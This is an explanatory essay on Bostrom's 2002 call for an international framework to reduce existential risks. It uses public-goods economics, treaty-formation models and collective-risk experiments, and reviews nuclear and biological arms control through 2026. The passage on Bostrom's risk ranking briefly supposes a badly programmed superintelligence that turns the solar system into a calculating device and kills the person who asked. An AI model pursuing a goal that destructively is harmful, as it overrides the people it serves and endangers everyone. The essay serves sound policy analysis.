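# Bostrom's 2002 call for an international framework against existential risks, and what followed

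## What Bostrom asked states to build in 2002

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of a setback so severe that most of what people might have achieved stays out of reach for good. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) surveyed such threats and closed with policy recommendations. One of them, two paragraphs long, called for a framework through which the world could reduce these risks together. He reasoned that everybody benefits from the reduction and that many of the risks lie beyond the reach of any one country's laws. Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons were already in force, and governments have since added summits, institutes and expert panels on artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom's two paragraphs leave a good deal open, so they need a close reading before anyone can judge whether any of these measures does what he had in mind.

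Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when he wrote the paper. He gave an early version as a talk in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned mainly with molecular nanotechnology (the construction of materials and machines atom by atom). He announced the first written version in *Existential Risks*, a mailing-list post of 12 May (Bostrom 2001). The abstract named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and the published text added nuclear war. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on Foresight's website, Bostrom wondered whether the text might become a white paper for the institute and pointed out that it gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002, after peer review. Most of the worked examples in its policy section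 still concern nanotechnology, which reflects the paper's origin.

### Which risks he meant

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrives at this definition by sorting risks by scope, the number of people at risk, and intensity, how badly each of them would fare. A risk is global in scope if it affects all of humankind and its successors. Its intensity is endurable if people could recover or cope, and terminal if it would kill or irreversibly cripple them. He adds probability as a third dimension.

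| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom does not class every terrible event as existential. A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade both count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but it is not existential in his classification. An existential disaster also does not have to kill everyone. Besides sudden extinction, which he calls a "bang", he describes futures in which people survive but never develop much further, develop only in a narrow and undesirable form, or slowly lose whatever they value.

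Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that it would ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but he counts the explosion as the first human-made existential risk because, given what was known then, the chance was not zero. An institution using this definition would have to spend some of its money on dangers that later turn out to be imaginary.

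The related term "global catastrophic risk" also covers less severe disasters. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, apply it to anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that hosted a conference on the subject that year, wrote on its *Global Catastrophic Risks* page that the term would cover an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people but not an earthquake that killed 10,000. It saw no need to set an exact threshold between the two. A 2022 act of the US Congress, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction, omitting the second half of Bostrom's definition.

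Bostrom ranked eleven possible causes of sudden extinction, roughly from most to least probable, and offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in third. Fourth was badly programmed superintelligence, in which people give the wrong goals to a machine far cleverer than they are. The rest, in order, were an engineered pathogen, a nanotechnology accident, something unforeseen, a physics experiment gone wrong, natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming. He thought it misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he presented this figure as his subjective opinion and gave no date for it.

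Nanotechnology heads the list because Bostrom thought tiny self-copying machines that feed on organic matter would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against them. Such machines could consume the biosphere. Inspectors would also struggle to detect the work, since it requires neither the rare isotopes nor the large factories that give away a nuclear weapons programme. AI has a more mixed role in the paper, and a reader in 2002 would not have taken the proposed framework for an AI regulator. His example of the danger is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But he also recommends developing superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which there is no defence against nanotechnology.

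### The two paragraphs of section 9.2

The recommendation, "Create a framework for international action", starts from the premise that reducing existential risk is a global public good. In economics, a public good is one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, give the textbook example of a lighthouse, which guides every passing ship without dimming for the next. Public goods can also be local or national, and Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, gives the examples of a fireworks display and national defence. For the global kind, Bostrom cites a United Nations Development Programme volume edited by Kaul, Grunberg and Stern (1999), *Global public goods*. Under its definition, the benefits must extend across groups of countries, populations and generations, as the benefits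 of human survival do.

People can enjoy a public good without paying for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. This free-riding is why such goods tend to be in short supply.

Long and Woolley argue that global public goods differ from other goods only when described abstractly, a criticism that bears on any institution built on the concept. Everyone can have health without taking it from anyone else, but a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at once, and a hospital can turn people away. Similarly, no country can be excluded from the benefits of humanity's survival, but the antidote stockpiles and protective gear that Bostrom recommends elsewhere in the paper can run out, and their owners can withhold them. So an agreement that everyone benefits from survival does not settle who pays for the antidotes or who gets them first.

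Bostrom opens with the ideal of an institutional framework through which the cost and the responsibility could be "shared fairly by all people". A state could bear the financial cost without the responsibility, or vice versa. He writes "people" where a diplomat would probably write "states", and he doesn't define a fair share. Equal shares per person would put the largest bills on the most populous countries, shares based on income would put them on the richest, and shares based on contribution to the danger would put them on whoever was developing the technology.

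If fair sharing proves impossible, Bostrom argues, the world should still attempt "some system" that supplies risk reduction "in something approaching optimal amounts". He places adequate protection above fairness, so a scheme in which two or three rich countries paid for nearly everything would still be worth having. In ordinary economic usage, the optimal amount of protection is the point at which a little more would cost as much as it is worth to everyone it protects. Bostrom gives no figure, and any figure would depend heavily on who counts as everyone. Earlier in the paper he observes that including future generations multiplies the harm from an existential disaster by a further factor, whose size depends on how far one discounts benefits to them. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree widely about how much protection is enough.

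In the second paragraph, Bostrom gives a separate reason for acting internationally, one that would hold even if funding were unlimited. Many existential risks, he writes, cannot be substantially reduced by measures internal to "one or even most countries". The paper contains exceptions, such as asteroids. He thinks more money for existing asteroid search programmes, such as NASA's, would help, and a single government could pay for a search that protects everyone, even if other countries were free-riding.

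Bostrom uses nanotechnology as his example of the harder case. He asks whether anyone would be safer if most countries banned a particular destructive device and enforced the ban, but a few "less scrupulous" governments carried on regardless. He implies that no one would be, though he acknowledges two recommendations later that the answer depends on the hazard. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work despite a few violations, but with machines that replicate themselves in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal". The framework would therefore need close to full participation for some dangers and much less for others.

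At the end of the section, Bostrom considers paying reluctant parties to join a treaty, but doubts that it would work. Strategic bargaining might make it infeasible to "bribe all the irresponsible parties", even if the treaty would leave every party better off. Any government that knows the others need its signature can keep raising its price. Bostrom does not develop this argument, but refers the reader to a welfare economics textbook and to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, a classic study of bargaining.

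In case a country refuses to accept regulation, Bostrom recommends that states "retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". A powerful state or a coalition would first try to persuade the country and, if that failed, would threaten or use force. He reserves preemptive action for extreme cases, in which failing to act would very probably end in existential catastrophe.

### The reasons behind the demand

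Most of the paper's argument for treating existential risks differently from other risks is in a short list of points in Section 2. Societies have usually learned to manage dangers such as reactor accidents and epidemics by suffering them, then limiting the damage and changing the rules. Bostrom calls this reactive approach unworkable for existential risks, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson or the loss would be permanent. He wants foresight instead, along with a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its "moral and economic" costs. He does not think foresight is enough, noting that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

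Bostrom adds that we cannot necessarily rely on institutions and security policies that grew out of dealing with other sorts of risk. This does not rule them out, since an arms control treaty designed for another purpose might still help reduce existential risks.

In the same list, Bostrom writes that "the market" may supply too little existential risk reduction. This covers only private buyers and sellers, but the later recommendation requires the argument to apply to states too. Within a country, the usual remedy is for the government to tax people and provide the good itself. No such government exists among countries, and the paper leaves the reader to extend the argument to them. Bostrom also writes that when a major existential risk calls for action, national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for standing by. States would find this unwelcome, since they join treaties by consent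 and can leave most of them by choice.

Bostrom states his broadest goal, which goes well beyond a fund or a forum, at the end of section 9.5, a section otherwise about practical programmes for particular risks. He advises countries to move gradually away from relying on their own military power for safety and to build an "integrated international security system" instead. Its purpose would be to stop arms races and keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. In the next sentence he says that the question of which policies would best achieve this is "beyond the scope of this paper".

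### What the proposal leaves out

Bostrom does not specify which new or existing body would run the framework, or what its mandate or budget would be. Nor does he say how members would vote, whether a majority could bind the rest, or how anyone would verify that governments were complying. Other parts of the paper contain fragments of a design. The nanotechnology regime he imagines in the passage on preemption includes "a thorough monitoring program", but he does not say who would do the monitoring or what right of entry they would have. For risky physics experiments, he suggests a public watchdog with authority to commission reviews in advance, but does not say whether it should be national or international. He also favours better surveillance technology because it would make regulation easier to enforce, and thinks citizens should be able to monitor those who carry out the surveillance.

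Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a misguided world government that permanently halts progress and a repressive global regime that nobody can remove. A framework strong enough to compel every state would need safeguards against becoming either of these, but he also leaves this gap unfilled. He does not oppose central authority in principle. In an appendix, he suggests that a single highest-level decision-maker, which could be a democratic world government, may be the only way to avert one kind of slow decline. He leaves to others the constitutional details that would separate such a government from a tyranny.

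Bostrom's paper is a survey, and he calls his recommendations tentative, so it would be unfair to hold all this against it. But it doesn't provide a blueprint for judging later institutions. At most, it supports a set of questions to ask about them.

| Test | Basis in the 2002 paper | Explicit or a reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the institution share costs? | Fair sharing of cost and responsibility (9.2) | Explicit, as an ideal |
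| Does it supply enough protection? | Provision in nearly optimal amounts (9.2) | Explicit |
| Does it reach holdouts? | Limits of national laws and of paying states to join (9.2) | Explicit as a problem; the requirement follows from it |
| Does it cover existential risks as a class? | Treatment of these risks as one category (sections 2 and 9) | A reading |
| Does it act before a disaster? | Rejection of trial and error (section 2) | Explicit, but absent from 9.2 |

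A holdout, in the third test, is a state that refuses to join an agreement, whether from conviction or to extract a better price.

The fourth test is the most open to dispute. In its favour, Bostrom argues at length that existential risks share features that make it useful to treat them as a special category, and he opens section 9.2 by referring to existential risk reduction in general. Against it, he uses the plural "such goods" in the same sentence, his only example in 9.2 is a ban on one destructive technology, and in section 9.5 he recommends separate programmes for separate hazards. A patchwork of treaties, one for each danger, would be consistent with his words if it left no large gaps. But a patchwork deals poorly with the seventh entry on his list, unforeseen danger, because no treaty can name it in advance. That is the best reason for keeping the test, though it is an inference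 from the paper's logic that Bostrom does not draw himself.

The fifth test requires action before an existential disaster, but not necessarily before any lesser harm. A government would pass if it built an institution after a smaller accident, in time to prevent an existential one. Bostrom notes that smaller meteor impacts have helped people estimate the odds of one that would destroy our species. He thought that no such precedent existed for most of the serious risks.

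## Why states acting alone supply too little protection

Bostrom did not spell out why governments, like markets, might supply too little protection against existential risks. Economists had already made most of the argument in their work on pollution and fisheries. Working through their models, which need only a few numbers, shows where the 2002 argument holds and where it goes too far.

### A hundred equal states

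Suppose that N states face a common danger, and that each dollar a state spends on protection gives every state, including itself, extra safety worth b dollars. If b is less than 1 but N times b is more than 1, the protection is worth more to the world than it costs, but a state that pays for it gets back less than it spends. No state then acts alone, although all would gain if all acted.

With 100 states and a b of 0.051, if every state contributes 1, each receives 5.1 and ends up 4.1 better off. A state that stops contributing keeps its 1 and loses only 0.051 of benefit, a net gain of 0.949. This gain is the same however many others contribute, so every state has a reason to stop, and the result is no effort. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

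The assumption that b is below 1 needs checking case by case for existential risks. A large, rich country has so much to lose that the benefit to it alone may cover the cost of a cheap measure. The free-riding argument applies to protection that is expensive compared with what any one state stands to lose, or thinks it stands to lose.

The economist Scott Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of any third party that can enforce agreements between states. He finds that assigning property rights and letting states bargain sometimes works instead. Iceland extended its fishing limit in steps, from three miles before 1930 to two hundred in 1975. Other states eventually accepted the claim, which let Iceland keep foreign boats out and manage the fish stock better. But property rights work only for things that stay inside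 a boundary, and a pathogen or a self-copying machine would not.

### Why the treaty stops at twenty members

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much a treaty can achieve if states remain members only when it is in their own interest. In the simplest model of such a treaty, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

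With the numbers above, each unit of effort by a member is worth 0.051 to every member. If there are 19 members, a unit is worth 0.969 to the members combined, less than the 1 a member gives up to provide it, so they do nothing. If there are 20, it is worth 1.02 and they all contribute. Each member then gains a net 0.02, while each of the 80 outsiders gains 1.02 without contributing.

This arrangement is stable. If one member left, the remaining 19 would stop contributing, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.02. An outsider that joined as the twenty-first member would get 0.071 instead of 1.02, so it stays out. The world gains 82, a fifth of the 410 it would gain under full cooperation. The model does not determine which twenty states join, and each member would rather be one of the eighty outsiders.

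The size of the treaty depends on how much each contribution benefits each country, and hardly at all on the number of states. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give an example in which a contribution costs 5 and brings every country 2. The self-enforcing treaty then has three members, whether the world contains three countries or many more. In a world of 100 such countries, full cooperation would leave each country 195 better off, but three contributors would deliver only 3% of the possible gain. In this model, a treaty achieves the smallest share of the possible gain when cooperation is worth most.

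Barrett reached a similar result in a second model, in which states interact repeatedly and can punish one another, but only in ways they would not later want to renegotiate. In both models, treaties do little when many countries share the problem.

A long list of signatories is weak evidence that a treaty supplies enough protection, because a treaty that requires very little can have 190 members that all comply. Many real treaties include nearly every country, and Barrett himself calls the record of compliance exemplary, perhaps because a state that breaks its word finds it harder to make later agreements. But the model concerns effort beyond what states would have made anyway.

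### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

The model adds up everyone's contributions, which suits greenhouse gas cuts and research funding. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) showed that other rules are possible. The level of protection is the largest single contribution under a best-shot rule and the smallest under a weakest-link rule. In a correction to that paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the level of protection and xᵢ is party i's contribution.

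Asteroid deflection is close to the best-shot case, since one successful mission protects everybody and a second adds little. Containing self-copying machines is close to the weakest-link case, because one careless laboratory could release them however strict the others are.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods, and their laboratory games strongly supported this. In a best-shot game, everyone except the top contributor can contribute less without reducing anyone's protection, whereas a player who contributes less in a weakest-link game reduces its own protection along with everyone else's.

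The amount of free-riding does not reliably show how well countries are protected. If one country had a rocket that could stop an approaching asteroid, and valued its own survival above the cost of the launch, every other country could ignore the asteroid and still survive. With a weakest-link good, protection can be poor even when no country is free-riding, because one government doubts the danger or has no trained inspectors. For such goods, sending money and expertise to the least capable country may improve protection more than further effort by the most capable.

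### Whether a partial ban buys any safety

Bostrom implied that a partial ban on a destructive technology would make nobody safer. Whether he was right depends on how dangerous one country is by itself. Suppose ten states can build the technology, and each one that does has an independent probability p of causing a global disaster. The overall risk is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ if all ten build it, and falls to p if nine abstain.

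| Chance that one active state causes disaster | Risk with ten active states | Risk with one active state |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% |

Bostrom's answer is about right for the bottom row but wrong for the top row, where a ban with one holdout removes nearly nine-tenths of the danger. A 2% chance of ending civilisation is still enormous, so this case matters. For hazards of that kind, a treaty can be well worth having even if it doesn't reach every holdout.

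The order in which states join also matters. If each of the ten active states has a 90% chance of causing the catastrophe, the first eight abstentions lower the total risk only from near certainty to 99%. The ninth lowers it to 90% and the tenth to zero. Such a ban would be hard to start because its early members would barely reduce the risk in return for what they gave up. The last active state would still have a 90% chance of destroying itself along with everyone else. A government that believed this estimate would stop, so a holdout probably disbelieves it or trusts its own engineers to be more careful, and evidence might persuade it more than money would.

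The calculation assumes that the ten risks are independent. Suppose instead that all ten states would copy the same flawed design, and that the flaw has a 2% chance of being fatal. The overall risk is then 2% whether one state builds it or all ten do, so nine states abstaining would not reduce it. A state that continues might also speed up once its rivals stop, or hire their scientists.

A partial ban looks better if the 2% is a yearly figure. With ten active states, the chance of disaster would reach 50% in about three and a half years. With only one, that would take about 34 years. The three extra decades could be enough to build defences, and Bostrom wanted limits on nanotechnology for that purpose, to last until countermeasures were ready.

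### The price of the last signature

If a ban works only when every state takes part, the willing states could pay the others to comply. Suppose the willing states would gain 100 in total from the ban, and ten holdouts would each lose 5 by complying. Paying each holdout 7 would take 70 of the 100 gained and leave everyone better off.

But if nine of the holdouts accept 5 each, the tenth can ask for up to 55 before the willing states would rather walk away. If all ten ask for 11, the total is 110 and the deal fails. No single holdout can then save it by asking for less, because the other nine demands come to 99, which leaves 1 for the tenth, and compliance would cost it 5. At least several holdouts would have to lower their demands together, and each would prefer that the others do it.

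Holdouts can demand a lot when all ten states must sign. If eight signatures were enough, the willing states could leave out the two that demanded the most, so holdouts would have to compete by asking for less. Verification and defensive technology can therefore reduce the concessions needed to secure a treaty, as well as its risks, because a world that can tolerate a couple of states staying out does not have to meet the last one's demands.

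Barrett, by contrast, thinks enforcing an agreement is harder than dividing the gains. Compensating payments can in principle leave every country better off than with no agreement, but on their own they do almost nothing to enforce it. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Rich countries paid poor ones to take part, which helped, but this raised the problem of making sure the rich countries paid. In the example above, the willing states would have to raise up to 100 among themselves, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. Barrett's view is compatible with Bostrom's worry, because Bostrom is concerned with how much holdouts will demand to sign, while Barrett is concerned with whether countries will keep to the agreement afterwards.

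### What happened in the laboratory

In the models, governments act only out of rational self-interest. People in experiments often give more than such models predict, so economists have tested the same incentives on volunteers, using real money.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group reached €120, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group, and they knew this chance from the start.

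A fair share was €20, which left each player €20 to keep. At a 90% risk of loss, players in a group that paid nothing would keep €4 on average, so reaching the target was clearly worthwhile, but only five of ten groups did. At 50%, paying nothing left an average of €20, the same as paying a fair share, and one group in ten succeeded. At 10%, paying nothing left €36 on average, so it was the sensible choice, and every group missed the target. A government that privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% may be in much the same position, unless it gives the loss far more weight than the students gave their €40.

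In those games, everyone knew how much effort would be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member, including the buyer. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and announced how much they meant to contribute, but neither was binding.

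Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Eight of them avoided the loss, and in each of the two failures a single player had given far less than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. In the remaining 20 groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid. None of these groups avoided the loss. Sixteen bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it.

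The reason is how much an expensive chip is worth to the player who buys it. When the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but brings on a loss of €15, so free-riding leaves that player worse off. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each extra chip within that range cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The lower risk is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and with the ordinary €0.05 return the chip is worth €0.20, well below its €1 price. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. The players therefore faced the free-riding model again, with b = 0.2 and N = 10.

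In the groups that were uncertain only about the threshold, players proposed an average group target of 166 chips and pledged about 16 each, but gave fewer than 8.

By this reasoning, an expensive chip pays for itself as long as the range of possible thresholds is narrower than €15 ÷ (€1 − €0.05), or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges above and below this value, with ten groups of ten students for each range.

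| Possible threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was twice as wide, 20 chips instead of 10, no group succeeded. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions. If so, only the three rows between them are new evidence.

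For most existential risks, nobody can say how many inspections or how many years of delay would be enough, and in these games that kind of uncertainty makes cooperation harder. But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If failure had cost each player €150, the same formula would have put the line at a range of 158 chips, and a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, a range of only 100, would have been on the safe side. An existential catastrophe is about as large a loss as there can be. Fear of it could discipline governments even under great uncertainty, provided that they weighed the loss at something like its full size, which leaders who care mainly about the next few years would not do.

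### How far students can stand for states

These students were playing for a few tens of euros, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each of them a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. The students decided once, anonymously, and all accepted the rules and the odds. Governments argue about the odds, and they deal with each other for decades on many subjects at once, which gives them ways to reward and punish each other that the students lacked.

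Differences between states may help them cooperate. Waichman (2019) varied the players' wealth and potential losses in a similar game. Groups whose members faced unequal losses succeeded more often than groups of identical players, while unequal wealth made no significant difference.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups also did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected. This held even when the players came from different cultures, but determined free-riders ignored what others shared.

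Negotiators also answer to the people they represent. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) outlines a version of the game with 18 players split into six "countries" of three. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let players elect representatives to decide for them and vote them out between games. Voters tended to favour selfish representatives, who contributed less and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. Elections may therefore lead to tougher bargaining without necessarily preventing an agreement.

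The experiments are best read as tests of whether people respond to the incentives as the theory claims, and on the whole they do. The success rates, such as eight out of ten groups of students in Magdeburg, can't be used to estimate how often a treaty would succeed.

### Changing the incentives

Economists' main proposal is to stop relying on voluntary effort and tie the public good to something that states can withhold from one another, usually trade. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise tariffs against that country alone, but they cannot exclude a free-rider from the benefits of global safety.

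In the example of the hundred states, an outsider saves 0.949 by not contributing. If every treaty member restricts trade with outsiders, at no loss to itself, an outsider loses 0.02 per member. Twenty members can inflict a loss of only 0.40, so outsiders stay out. Forty-eight can inflict a loss of 0.96, which is just enough to make joining worthwhile.

A minimum-participation clause can get the treaty past this tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only once 49 states have ratified it, a state loses nothing by signing early, and once it does take effect, each member faces 48 others that would penalise it for leaving. The remaining 51 states then join too, and nobody has to impose the sanctions. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol to this design. The protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members and set a threshold for entry into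 force.

The weakness in the case for trade sanctions is the assumption that they cost nothing to impose and that their targets won't retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on imports from non-members. His analysis assumes that every country agrees in advance not to retaliate, a promise Barrett and Dannenberg find hard to believe. They show that if countries can retaliate, linking trade to the public good either changes nothing or creates a game with one good outcome and one bad one, and states can end up with the bad one.

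In their laboratory version, groups tried the link more often when any one player could impose it, but they coordinated less well. When it needed a large enough majority vote, groups tried it less often but succeeded more, and on balance they earned more. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate but linked climate agreements on individual gases, which is closer to a patchwork of treaties than to a single framework.

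Some treaties need less coercion. The MARPOL convention on pollution from ships set a technical standard for oil tankers. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, each country that adopted the standard gave others more reason to adopt it, and coastal states could turn non-complying tankers away from their ports. A safety standard for a dangerous technology might spread in the same way if firms had to meet it to sell abroad.

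*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that countries pay into a common fund at the start and get refunds according to how much they cut emissions, so a country that slackens loses money it has already paid. This eases the worry that rich countries will not pay later, but the scheme depends on measuring each country's effort, and carbon emissions are much easier to measure than restraint in a secret laboratory.

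These designs only partly transfer to existential risks. Sanctions can bring in governments that value trade, and an ozone treaty can work without the few that don't. Where a single breach could be fatal, even one holdout matters, and it is likely to be the government that cares least about lost trade. Minimum-participation clauses can also obstruct a treaty as well as support it. In the free-riding model, a member stays because it gains from the treaty, which would collapse without it. But if a clause required all ten capable states to sign, each state that stood to lose by complying could block the treaty until its demands were met.

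Restricting the bargain to a few decisive states does little to solve this problem unless each of them has enough at stake to repay its own effort. With ten states and a b of 0.51, full cooperation is again worth 4.1 to each, but a self-enforcing treaty has only two members and again delivers a fifth of the possible gain. With five states and a b of 1.02, each state gains by acting alone, so the problem disappears.

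Barrett adds that small groups of neighbours meet often and can return one another's favours and injuries. If two states are cooperating and one cheats, the other can punish it by withdrawing cooperation, but with three states this also hurts an innocent party. This favours direct deals between the main nuclear powers, and perhaps between the few countries whose companies build the most capable AI systems. Such deals weaken as the technology spreads to more states. Bostrom expected nanotechnology to spread quickly because most of the research leading up to it would already be openly published.

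## International arrangements for hazards other than AI

When Bostrom wrote in 2002, existing arrangements already partly addressed many of the risks on his list. The United States and Russia, formerly the Soviet Union, had been making bilateral agreements on their nuclear arsenals for thirty years. States had also agreed to treaties on biological weapons and the climate and to rules on reporting epidemics, and NASA was searching for large asteroids. Some of these arrangements have since expanded, while others have lapsed.

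### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and a series of bilateral treaties limited the American and Russian arsenals. The bilateral limits matter more under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because he did not count even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as existential. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian.

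Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member agrees not to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The inspectors check nuclear material against what each government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a nuclear weapons programme at sites it had never declared. The agency responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors into undeclared sites, but only in states that choose to accept it.

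The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty probably helped, though American security guarantees also gave countries such as Germany and Japan a reason not to build their own.

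Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years, and a final document needs unanimous approval. According to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), they last agreed on one in 2010 and failed for the third time in a row in May 2026. Geo News reported that negotiators had already removed the draft's expressions of concern about North Korea and its call for the United States and Russia to start talks on new limits. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran, whereas Jiji Press mentions differences over disarmament. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, proliferation and civilian nuclear energy. The treaty and its inspections continue without a final document, so the practical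 damage is hard to measure.

In 2002 the START I treaty capped the United States and Russia at 6,000 warheads each under its counting rules, with inspections. Its eventual successor, New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the caps. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

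President Putin had offered to observe the caps for another year. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when the White House spokeswoman was asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the old terms, she answered "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

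The main obstacle is a dispute over who must take part. The American government wants China included. China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia replies that if China joins, Britain and France should too. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at roughly 4,000 warheads each and expects China to have about 1,000 by 2030. According to Tandon, China has at least 600 now and is adding about 100 a year. The American concern about a growing third arsenal is reasonable, but insisting on China's participation leaves nine-tenths of the world's warheads without a cap while China, which has about a twentieth of them, decides whether to negotiate.

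On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but neither *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (Anews, 2026) nor *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports any limit on weapons or deadline for reaching one.

### Engineered pathogens

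The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing, and Russia acknowledged this only in 1992.

Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. Inspection is technically difficult because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, whose text dates from 2019, contrast the biological convention's support unit of three people with the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, which had around 500 staff and about €70 million a year.

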